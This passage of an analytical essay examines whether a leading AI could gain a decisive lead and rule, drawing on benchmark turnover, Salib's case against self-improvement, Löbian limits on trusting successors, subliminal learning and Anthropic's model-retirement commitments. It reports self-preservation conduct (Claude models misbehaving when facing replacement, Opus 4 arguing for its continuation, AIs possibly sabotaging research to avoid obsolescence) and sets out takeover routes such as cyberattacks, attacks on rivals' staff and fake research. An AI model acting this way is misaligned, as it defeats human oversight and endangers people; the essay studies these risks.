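
Ramsahoye mentions the British East India Company's ban on burning widows in India. The practice was terrible, but the ban came from a conquering company that Indians couldn't vote out. Indian reformers such as Ram Mohan Roy had also campaigned against the practice. Their criticism helped make the case for the ban, but imposing it required a ruler backed by force.

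## How quickly leading AI systems are replaced, and when a lead could last

An AI, or the people controlling it, could rule the world only after pulling far ahead of every rival. No AI model has yet stayed ahead for much more than a year, and recent leaders have usually been overtaken within weeks. A future leader might stay ahead longer if its lead gave it a way to keep the others from catching up.

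### The record since GPT-4

The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The company's o1 model had the next-longest lead, which lasted just over three months.

*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder about Epoch's data, dates the end of GPT-4's lead to February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

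Leads have stayed short. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led from September 2026 until November 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable a score of 174 and Astra 169. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable's score, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

The seven-week figure overstates how often the lead passes between companies, because some of the changes were a company overtaking its own earlier model. In Epoch's data, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7 in December 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April. The website Globaia, which also uses Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes of lead between developers from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2.

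Other changes were too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, but the margin of error on each score was several points. The leader also depends on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the results down by field and shows Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, although GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, run by the company Artificial Analysis.

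Even a perfect ranking would cover only the products that companies chose to release. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that AI companies have stronger models they haven't released. A company could therefore trail in the rankings and still have the strongest model.

The record also comes only from systems that could not stop their rivals. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The rapid replacement of such systems does not show that a rival would soon replace one able to sabotage other companies' research.

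### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them. These open-weight models trail the leading models by several months. The delay can be estimated from Epoch's table of scores by finding when a closed model first scored at least as well as a given open one.

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | Earlier closed model | Delay |
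|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.6 | o3, April 2025 | 7½ months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.4 | GPT-5, August 2025 | almost 6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

The scores are too uncertain to show whether the delay is growing. The open models may also do better on tests than in ordinary use, which would make the real delay longer.

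Even with a delay of five to eight months, a leader can't keep most abilities to itself for long. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment with a later open model, GLM 5.3. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches every user, and an attacker can study the fix to find the weakness it repairs. GLM 5.3 used this method to break into six versions of the Firefox browser in a sealed test environment, for about $1,000 each and without human help, but it failed against Chrome.

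### Why rivals catch up

A successful idea is easier to copy than to discover. Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that models gain a lot from reasoning at length before they answer, other developers knew what to aim for. DeepSeek published a method for training such a model in January 2025, only months later. Researchers who change jobs also bring knowledge of failed experiments, which developers rarely publish.

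A competitor can also learn from the leading model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Companies try to prevent this. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* mentions new safeguards against it, and Mowshowitz's *AI #192* refers to fraudulent distillation on a massive scale through a flaw that OpenAI has since fixed. A company could end distillation by refusing to sell access to its best model, but it would lose income it needs for the next one.

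Rivals also share suppliers. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in October 2026 it arranged $63 billion of debt to pay for TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. Google was therefore supplying the company that overtook it a few weeks later. This copying and sharing probably also makes rival models more alike.

Developers could slow the spread of ideas by keeping more secrets, and there are signs they are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research there. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers."

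### Chips and money

Competitors can't copy a data center the way they can copy leaked secrets. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. At that rate, to keep its share of new chips for four years, a developer would have to increase its purchases about 39-fold.

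Few companies can raise that much money, so the number of serious contenders may shrink. But several American companies can, and chip makers have good reasons to sell to all of them. Scarcity therefore does much more to keep newcomers out than to keep the leader ahead of its existing rivals.

Cheaper models also reduce the advantage of having the most chips. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task. Astra had come out two and a half months earlier.

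### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A leader could also pull away if its AI helped it build a better AI, which then helped even more with the next. Until recently, the evidence for this came mostly from the developers. Anthropic's report on its Opus 5.5 model estimated that progress had sped up at least 1.5 times, and its report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. In informal polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a faster worker doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

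Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026 as they had been earlier. METR used Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI was adding about 70% of the earlier rate of progress, and other changes were adding about 20%.

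This effect is large but falls well short of self-sustaining progress, in which each AI would produce a better one without needing ever more people, chips and money. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, according to METR, AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own." ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his comment. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, but computing power was still growing, and progress might have slowed without that growth.

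That could change quickly. METR saw nothing that would clearly slow progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But the data are a weak basis for extrapolation, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

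It's unclear whether faster research is helping one company get further ahead of its rivals. If Anthropic moved 1.9 times as fast as a rival for a year, it would gain almost 11 months of progress at the rival's pace. Yet OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 about a week after its release, presumably because OpenAI's researchers have good AI assistants too. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the acceleration is only 1.4 times when METR includes every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than others do.

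### How fast a leader would have to be

In an essay on whether one AI or many will dominate, Beren Millidge writes that the leading AI can pull away only if its capability doubles in a period much shorter than its lead time over its closest competitor.

Suppose the competitor follows the same path as the leader, but some time behind. The leader's advantage is then

2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

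If capability doubles every four months, a developer with a three-month lead is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as the one behind it. If capability doubled every two weeks, the same lead (counted as 12 weeks) would contain six doublings, and the leader would be 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

One way to measure capability is by the length of the tasks an AI can finish by itself, which Globaia says has been doubling about every four months. If the competitor's AI could do a job that takes a person one working day, an advantage of 1.7 would let the leader's AI do a job that takes a person 1.7 days, and an advantage of 64 would let it do one that takes 64 working days, or about three months.

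METR's estimate makes a modest difference here. If the same acceleration cut the doubling time from four months to about two, a three-month lead would amount to a factor of 2.7.

The 64-fold advantage would also stop growing once the competitor reached the same stage and began doubling every two weeks. If improvements became harder to find, the advantage would shrink. Suppose the leader's first doubling took 2 weeks, the next 4, the next 8 and the next 16. After 14 weeks, it would have improved eightfold. If a competitor then started on the same path, it would also have improved eightfold after another 14 weeks, but the leader would by then have improved less than fifteenfold in total. The leader's advantage would have fallen from eightfold to about 1.8-fold.

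Millidge leans weakly toward the view that improvements will get harder. Developers must double the resources they put into training for each further fixed reduction in a model's errors. Progress in algorithms has been roughly steady, even though the number of people and the amount of money devoted to it have grown quickly. But computer chips improved exponentially for decades, and as far as he knows, staff and investment did not grow to match.

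He also doubts the doubling time could be very short. Early forecasters who predicted an AI that improved itself within hours assumed it would think about as fast as a processor calculates, but today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Training a successor takes three to six months, he says, so a leader with a three-month head start might complete one round of improvement before its rival caught up. Buying chips and connecting power supplies also takes months or years.

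Training time may be a less reliable obstacle than it looks. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks apart, although it may have been working on both at once. An AI might also improve without full retraining, by learning new skills as it worked or by rewriting the ordinary software around it. Millidge mentions both possibilities and says nobody can predict the outcome with much confidence.

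### From a lead to control

Even an advantage of 64 isn't yet a decisive strategic advantage, because the leader would have to turn its intelligence into power before its rivals caught up. Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely related, though Millidge thinks AIs could apply their intelligence more widely than people do.

The methods a leading AI could use to keep its lead differ mainly in how long they take. A cyberattack could be the fastest. An AI that got into a rival's computers could delete the rival's models or introduce small errors that engineers would struggle to find. A biological attack on a rival's staff might take weeks or months to prepare. An AI could also mislead competitors by publishing convincing but false research. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long if the lead lasted only a few months.

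A small lead might grow, without any single decisive act, until nobody could resist the leader, if a larger AI could always earn more and buy more computers. The conflicting interests and slow communication that eventually limit large human organizations might not limit copies of one AI.

The usual answer to a strong leader is an alliance of its rivals. If the leader is 1.7 times as strong as each of three equal rivals, the three together are still much stronger than it is. If it is 64 times as strong as each, an alliance would need more than 64 members to be stronger. This assumes that the allies' strengths simply add up, which favors the alliance. Millidge expects alliances partly because players in multiplayer strategy games regularly unite against whoever is winning. He admits that this happens less reliably in history, where communication was slow and rulers wanted other things besides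 relative power.

His argument implies that good security at AI companies, which would stop a hostile AI from disabling its competitors, would also stop a well-meaning AI from disabling a hostile one. It also implies that a developer that expected the leader to rule badly might have reason to race even if it couldn't win, because a smaller gap would leave the leader less time to take control. But racing would also leave everyone less time to check whether their systems were safe.

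### Would the first AGI project become a world government?

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. If the project could make its AIs obey, someone would have to decide whom they obeyed, and the most obvious choice would be the project's own board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems that might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a similar AI. The board would decide whether to share that power, for instance by publishing the weights.

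This depends on what Forethought calls an intelligence explosion being fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but says nobody knows how fast, long-lasting or concentrated it would be. It also allows for a much less dramatic outcome, in which progress meets obstacles and competitors soon catch up. The turnover among current models fits that outcome better, though it doesn't rule out a sudden change later.

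Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its government has far more force and can monitor or seize the company. A government's project faces weaker limits, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless they got a copy of the AI. A group of governments would be harder to threaten, since it could include the entire chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside.

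The note nevertheless recommends a group of democratic governments, because each could oppose another that became authoritarian. It recommends this over a global democracy, which it describes as unlikely to be feasible because the United States would have to give up a lot of power. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from moving away from a single ruler. Going from one person to 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about another ten. But the number of people is a poor measure of diversity, because the billions left out could hold values that hardly anyone in the coalition shares.

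Forethought would make the arrangement temporary, binding members to renegotiate it after a set number of years, when people could use advanced AI to help design something better. Until then, each country's share of the vote would be fixed so that none could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. Forethought concedes that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed. Renegotiation would also require the most powerful members to give up an advantage voluntarily.

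These are weakly held suggestions from work that Forethought doesn't plan to continue, and they only concern what would be desirable if the project did become a world government. But bringing potential rivals into one project would make a world government more likely, because it would remove some of the competitors most able to catch up. The countries left outside might try to steal the AI or attack the project before it was finished. Forethought therefore suggests promising them large benefits and credible protection of their sovereignty, but they would have to trust that promise after they had lost the power to enforce it.

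## Would an AI build a successor, or accept one?

So far, companies have decided when to replace their AI models. An AI that ran its own research might have to make that decision itself. Becoming more capable would help it achieve almost any goal, but the more capable system might no longer have the AI's original goal.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient benefits for the rest of its existence, but a change that accidentally alters its goal does damage for just as long. For example, an agent that loves books might end up wanting to burn them because of a faulty modification or a suggestion from an arsonist. Omohundro therefore expected AIs to study themselves closely and make their goals explicit before they changed anything. He had no doubt that they would then go ahead with the changes. If people stopped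 an AI from editing its own code, for instance, it could build another program to do what it couldn't.

Omohundro allowed a few exceptions to the rule that an AI would protect its goal, and one of them depends on having rivals. An AI might give itself a real desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm its own interests, and reveal this desire to others to deter attacks. A singleton would have no rivals to deter, so it would lack this reason to change its goal.

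### Salib's case against self-improvement

Peter Salib, the legal scholar who co-wrote *Liberalism Forever*, thinks the danger to an AI's goals could stop it from improving itself at all. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the standard argument that AI threatens humans and applies it to an AI that is considering a stronger successor. The standard argument says that a highly capable system could have any goal, that almost any goal gives it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, and that nobody knows how to make sure its goal is the one its maker intended. None of this depends on the maker being human. An AI that makes paper clips might build a stronger AI to collect steel, then find its creation dismantling the computers it runs on. (Salib writes of what AIs "want" and "fear", but his argument only needs them to act as if they had goals.)

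An AI could end up competing with its successor even if it copied its own goal into it, an ability that might seem to give it an advantage over humans. Suppose its goal is to make as many paper clips as possible itself. A successor with an exact copy of this goal would want to make the paper clips itself, and the two would compete for metal. Salib expects such self-centered goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere in the world.

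An AI may also have learned to want something other than what its training rewarded, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests and used up a key on each one. There were always more chests than keys in training, so it learned to collect every key. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

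The paper clip AI might likewise have come to value bending metal, because bending metal earned it rewards. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original AI never cared about paper clips as such. To pass on its goal of bending metal, the original AI would have to find that goal among the billions of numbers in its weights, and it might be no better at reading them than human engineers are.

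*Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, defines the successor alignment problem as the problem an AI must solve to build more capable successors aligned with itself. Salib argues that an AI's behavior will depend on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognize the risk of doing so, and align a successor.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
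|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognize, align | Improves until it recognizes the risk, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognize | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognize, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognize, align, improve | Waits until it can both align and build a successor | Low |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

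Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognize the risk, then learn to improve itself, and only later learn to align a successor. An AI that understands machine learning well enough to improve itself should also understand that a stronger system might have different goals. Building a stronger AI is easier than building one that is also aligned. People fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide, and that people will then have a chance to solve alignment first.

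If alignment were easier than self-improvement, AIs could improve themselves without pausing. Salib finds this less alarming than it sounds, because people can already improve AI and so would probably be close to solving alignment too. The argument assumes that what is easy for an AI is also easy for people.

The argument is weaker in moving from recognizing a risk to refusing to take it. Suppose an aligned successor would achieve 1,000 units of whatever the AI values, and a misaligned one would achieve nothing. A ruling AI that expects to achieve 900 units by staying as it is should build the successor only if the chance of alignment is above 90%. An AI that expects its rivals to leave it with 20 units should build it if the chance is above 2%.

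Salib's argument therefore applies best to an AI that has already achieved most of its goals. Even without the decay that Hanson predicts, a singleton might stop improving itself because it had too much to lose. But with no rivals, it could spend centuries on the alignment problem and resume improving itself once it had solved it.

### Can the AI get around the problem?

An AI can become more powerful without creating a new mind. If it ran a thousand copies of itself at ten times its normal speed, they could do 10,000 days' work every day, or about 27 years' worth, as long as they could divide the work.

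Salib replies that copies with self-centered goals would compete, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. He also thinks a much faster mind might develop different priorities, and that people would have a good chance of noticing an AI that built its own chip factory. But an AI could manage many of these risks. It could delete each copy after a short task, and try a small increase in speed before a large one. It could also add tools, such as a program that designs proteins, without altering its own mind. These methods may produce smaller gains than a new kind of mind would, but the copies could work on alignment, which would shorten the pause Salib predicts.

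Another objection is that among many AIs, it takes only one that doesn't hesitate to build a successor. If 20 AIs could each build one, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them held back would be only about 12%. Competition would then favor an AI that went ahead, if its successor gained resources faster than the other AIs.

Salib thinks AIs might coordinate better than people do, because they could show one another their code and exact copies could predict one another's choices. He also suggests that the race might be easier to stop than it looks, because it may be a "stag hunt", in which each side would rather hold back as long as everyone else does. The AIs would then only need to reassure one another, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing no matter what the others do.

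But this reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Salib acknowledges, as Assadi does, that AIs might not be able to understand one another's code. An AI that could read a rival's intentions well enough to trust it could probably check its own successor too, and would then have little reason not to build one. Salib also expects the first AI able to improve itself to be the only one for a while, but rivals have recently caught up with the leading model within weeks.

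The most immediate objection is that developers, not AIs, make these decisions. METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, which builds the replacements for its current models. Salib accepts that people might push AI past human ability even if the AIs would prefer to stop. He suggests that the AIs might then sabotage the research by corrupting data or adding bugs, partly because developers tend to stop running obsolete models. His prediction of a plateau therefore applies mostly to AIs that control their own development or can secretly obstruct it, so the continued progress of current models doesn't refute it.

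Salib and Omohundro also assume that an AI will want to keep its present goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AIs would probably improve themselves if they could, but would probably not keep all their goals. An AI's values could change without anyone making a mistake, because it might have a jumble of conflicting drives and remove some of them when it reflected on itself. For example, an AI with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. The AI would consider this a repair, but people who had hoped it would stay curious would consider it a loss.

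### Can an AI prove that its successor is safe?

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a mathematical study of how an AI could come to trust its successor. They called the AIs in it "tiling agents". *Tiling agents* explains that the name refers to a repeating pattern, in which each AI creates a similar or slightly better version of itself that then does the same.

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms called T. It considers building a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't check every future action in advance, because the successor will think of things that it can't. It therefore needs a general argument:

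1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The AI can't prove the second step. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, for any statement *S*, if T can prove "if T proves *S*, then *S* is true", then T can prove *S* itself. If T could prove that whatever it proves is true, it could therefore prove everything, including "0 = 1" and "this deadly action is safe". Any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic has this limitation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

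The AI could approve a successor that used weaker axioms. Let T0 be some basic axioms, let T1 be T0 plus the principle that everything T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same principle for T1, and so on. An AI that uses T100 can approve a successor that uses T99, which can approve one that uses T98. After 100 replacements, the current AI uses T0 and can't approve another successor by this method. Each successor might be faster and know more about the world, but it could prove less than its predecessor.

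Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* describes the wider problem as making sure that an AI reasons reliably about future versions of itself, even far more intelligent ones. Later researchers made some progress by replacing proof with probability. They designed "reflective oracles", which let agents reason about others as complex as themselves. But these assume a device that can foresee the result of any computation, including its own, which nobody could build. A more realistic theory, logical induction, describes how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved. Researchers have used it to show that, under some conditions, an agent would keep its way of making decisions. Nobody has a general solution that covers an AI unsure of its own values.

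In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, the computer scientist Nada Amin suggests accepting a change to a program only if it comes with a proof. People can then prove things about the whole system even though it modifies itself. This should work well for requirements that engineers can state exactly, such as a rule against deleting certain files, but nobody can yet state "care about people" that precisely.

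The Löbian obstacle limits only what an AI can prove about its successors. A successor might have exactly the same goals even though nobody could prove it, so the obstacle doesn't show that stable goals are impossible. An AI could also act on strong evidence instead of proof, much as people do when they rely on their doctors and on their own future judgment.

But small risks would add up over many replacements. If each successor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the original goal for good, the chance that the goal survived 1,000 replacements would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the risk were one in a million each time, the chance of survival would be about 99.9%. An AI that relied on tests would therefore need extremely good ones if it expected to replace itself often.

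An AI that chose its successor by current performance might pass over a candidate whose descendants would be more capable. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own programs. Such systems usually build on the versions that score highest on programming tests, but Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score didn't match its potential for further self-improvement. Predicting the descendants' values would probably be harder than predicting their skill.

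### What passes from one model to the next?

A new model can inherit traits from an old one even when nobody intends it to, because developers may train it on similar data or on text the old model produced. A 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a method in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no mention of cats. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes chooses cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers later found it in a small Gemma model.

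Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model (the starting point from which developers train different versions), but not when the base models were different. A likely explanation is that the teacher's obsession slightly changes which numbers it chooses, and that learning to imitate those choices produces a similar obsession only in a student whose weights are nearly the same as the teacher's. Hidden traits should therefore spread more easily among one developer's related models than to a rival's model, though a rival could still copy traits visible in the teacher's answers.

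The effect may also depend on how developers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect might not occur when developers retrain a whole model. Many successors also have a new base model, so even the original finding doesn't imply that hidden traits pass through every generation. Evidence that a fondness for cats can pass to a student also doesn't show that a system of values would.

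A system's traits can outlast it, whether they pass to later systems through hidden signals or ordinary training. The leading model has changed often since 2024, but that doesn't show how often the leading model's values changed. Values can also change without the model being replaced, for instance if a developer retrains it and keeps its name. To find out whether values are changing, people would have to give successive models the same difficult choices and compare what they do.

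The same distinction affects whether an AI would accept being replaced. Salib says it might gladly accept if the successor were perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. An AI that wants forests to survive loses nothing when a better guardian takes over, but it would lose its whole purpose if its goal were to protect them itself. With either goal, it would have reason to resist a successor that came from a rival that wanted to cut the forests down.

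### What happens to retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and that Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement didn't share its values. Partly for this reason, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of future models that it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

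Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model had about future models, though it didn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to make the interviews standard and to give more help to users who were attached to a model, and Anthropic then did both. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

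Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to it, and that the company gave it a newsletter because it asked for a place to share its reflections. In its interview, Opus 3 said it was at peace with its retirement but hoped that its "spark" would "endure in some form" in later models. That would fit an AI that cares more about its traits than its survival, but Anthropic warns that the interview setting can bias a model's answers.

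Keeping the weights might make retirement less threatening to a model that wanted to survive, since the company could run it again. It would do much less to reassure a model that wanted to influence the world, because a stored model can't act. Stored weights may be more useful to people, who could run old models again and compare them with new ones if they came to suspect that AI values had changed over several generations.

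## Does progress need rivals?

An AI that knew how to build a better successor would still need a reason to build one and a way to tell whether it was better. AI companies get both from their rivals. Rivals also try different approaches, and take customers and money from companies whose approaches fail. A singleton would have to get these benefits by making its own parts compete under rules it chose.

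### A motive to improve

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the best-known reason to expect monopolists to invent less. Suppose a company earns 60 from an old product, and an invention would let whoever owns it earn 100. The company would gain only 40, because the new income would replace the old. A newcomer with no income to lose would gain the full 100. If the research costs 70, only the newcomer will pay for it. Economists call this the replacement effect.

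However, 60 of the newcomer's 100 comes from the company it displaces, so the two together gain only 40 from research that cost 70. Society comes out ahead only if customers gain more than 30, for instance through lower prices. A ruler would count the customers' gain if it cared about its people and not just its own income.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition discourages invention. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) explains that companies pay for research because they expect high profits afterwards. If competitors copy an invention at once, its price falls to what it costs to produce, and the inventor never recovers the money it spent on research. Patents exist partly to prevent this.

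A monopolist may also invent in order to keep newcomers out. Suppose it would earn 100 if it owned an invention, but only 35 if a newcomer owned it and the two shared the market. The monopolist would pay up to 65 to invent first, while the newcomer would pay only up to 35. But this motive exists only if there are possible newcomers. *Product Innovation Incentives* points out that Arrow's result applies to a secure monopolist, one that doesn't fear somebody else inventing first. A singleton would be more secure than any real company, so it fits Arrow's case unusually well. The paper finds, however, that even a secure monopolist can have the stronger incentive when the invention is a new product rather than a cheaper way to make an old one.

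A singleton would have one clear advantage in funding research. Companies learn from one another's research, so an inventor usually captures only part of the value of its work. If an invention costs 120 and brings 100 to its inventor and 100 to everybody else, no company will pay for it, but a singleton that valued the whole 200 would. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, most studies find that companies do less research than would be best for society because others share the benefits.

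### How much competition is best for invention?

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, looked for the effect of competition on invention at 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured invention by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, since strong competition keeps prices close to costs. Industries with margins of around 5% produced the most patents, and those with higher or lower margins produced fewer, so a graph of invention against competition looks like an upside-down U.

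Invention can also affect competition, for example if a successful inventor drives others out of business. Aghion and colleagues therefore also used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatizations and the European single market, and found much the same curve. When they measured research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape but wasn't statistically significant, because far fewer companies had reported their spending.

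Their explanation is that competition affects equals differently from firms that have fallen behind. These invented profits show how:

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equal firms pulls ahead | 40 rises to 50, a gain of 10 | 5 rises to 50, a gain of 45 |
| A firm that is behind catches up | 10 rises to 40, a gain of 30 | 0 rises to 5, a gain of 5 |

When competition is weak, firms that are behind soon catch up and then have little reason to go further. In most industries the firms are therefore evenly matched, and more competition would push them to invent. When competition is very strong, one firm soon pulls ahead and the others have little reason to catch up, so more competition mostly discourages them.

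Later studies disagree about the curve. Griffith and Van Reenen cite supporting evidence from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France. But a study of American data found less innovation where there was more competition, and a Spanish study found more innovation. Another study found that competition went with more innovation before 1982 but had no effect afterwards, and attributed the original curve to a badly specified model. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the curve has held up "reasonably well", and that competition helps innovation more often than it harms it. They aren't neutral judges, since Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study and Van Reenen has worked with several of its other authors.

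Evidence from individual cases is also mixed. Innovation increased after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. But a study of illegal American cartels found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after prosecutors stopped them, possibly because the members had more money for research.

*Will World Government Rot?* cites studies to show that dominant firms reduce innovation. One of them is the Swiss study on Griffith and Van Reenen's list, so it also counts as evidence that competition can be too strong.

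None of these studies covers a case without any rivals. Even the least competitive industries on the British graph had margins of only about 13%, and their companies still had to worry about imports, newcomers and bankruptcy. The evidence is a reasonable guide to whether five AI companies would invent more than two would, but a much weaker guide to what would happen if there were only one and no other could ever start.

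### What the ruler wants

Some of the reasons monopolists stagnate are specific to people. The economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Owners can't easily see how hard managers work, and managers who don't fear bankruptcy can put in less effort. An AI wouldn't get tired, though its parts might still neglect the common goal if they had goals of their own.

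Arrow's effect also depends on the inventor's goal. A company loses its old income when a new product replaces an old one, but an AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake wouldn't lose its old theorems by proving new ones. If Arrow's company skips the research, it also saves 70 that its owners can spend on something else. The AI would have no use for that 70 except to make later discoveries. It might postpone a project in favor of a better one, but it would never prefer to stop learning, whether or not it had rivals.

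Few goals are like this. An AI that wanted a peaceful society or a huge number of paper clips would value research only as a means, and might stop once it thought it knew enough. If it feared that improving itself would endanger its goal, as Salib expects, it might stop sooner.

Competition among a ruler's own research teams can't supply a motive that the ruler lacks. A prize of 100 for the first team to make an invention would give every team as much reason to try as Arrow's newcomer. But if the invention would bring the ruler only 40, the ruler would have no reason to offer more than 40, and no team would do research that cost 70.

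### A yardstick

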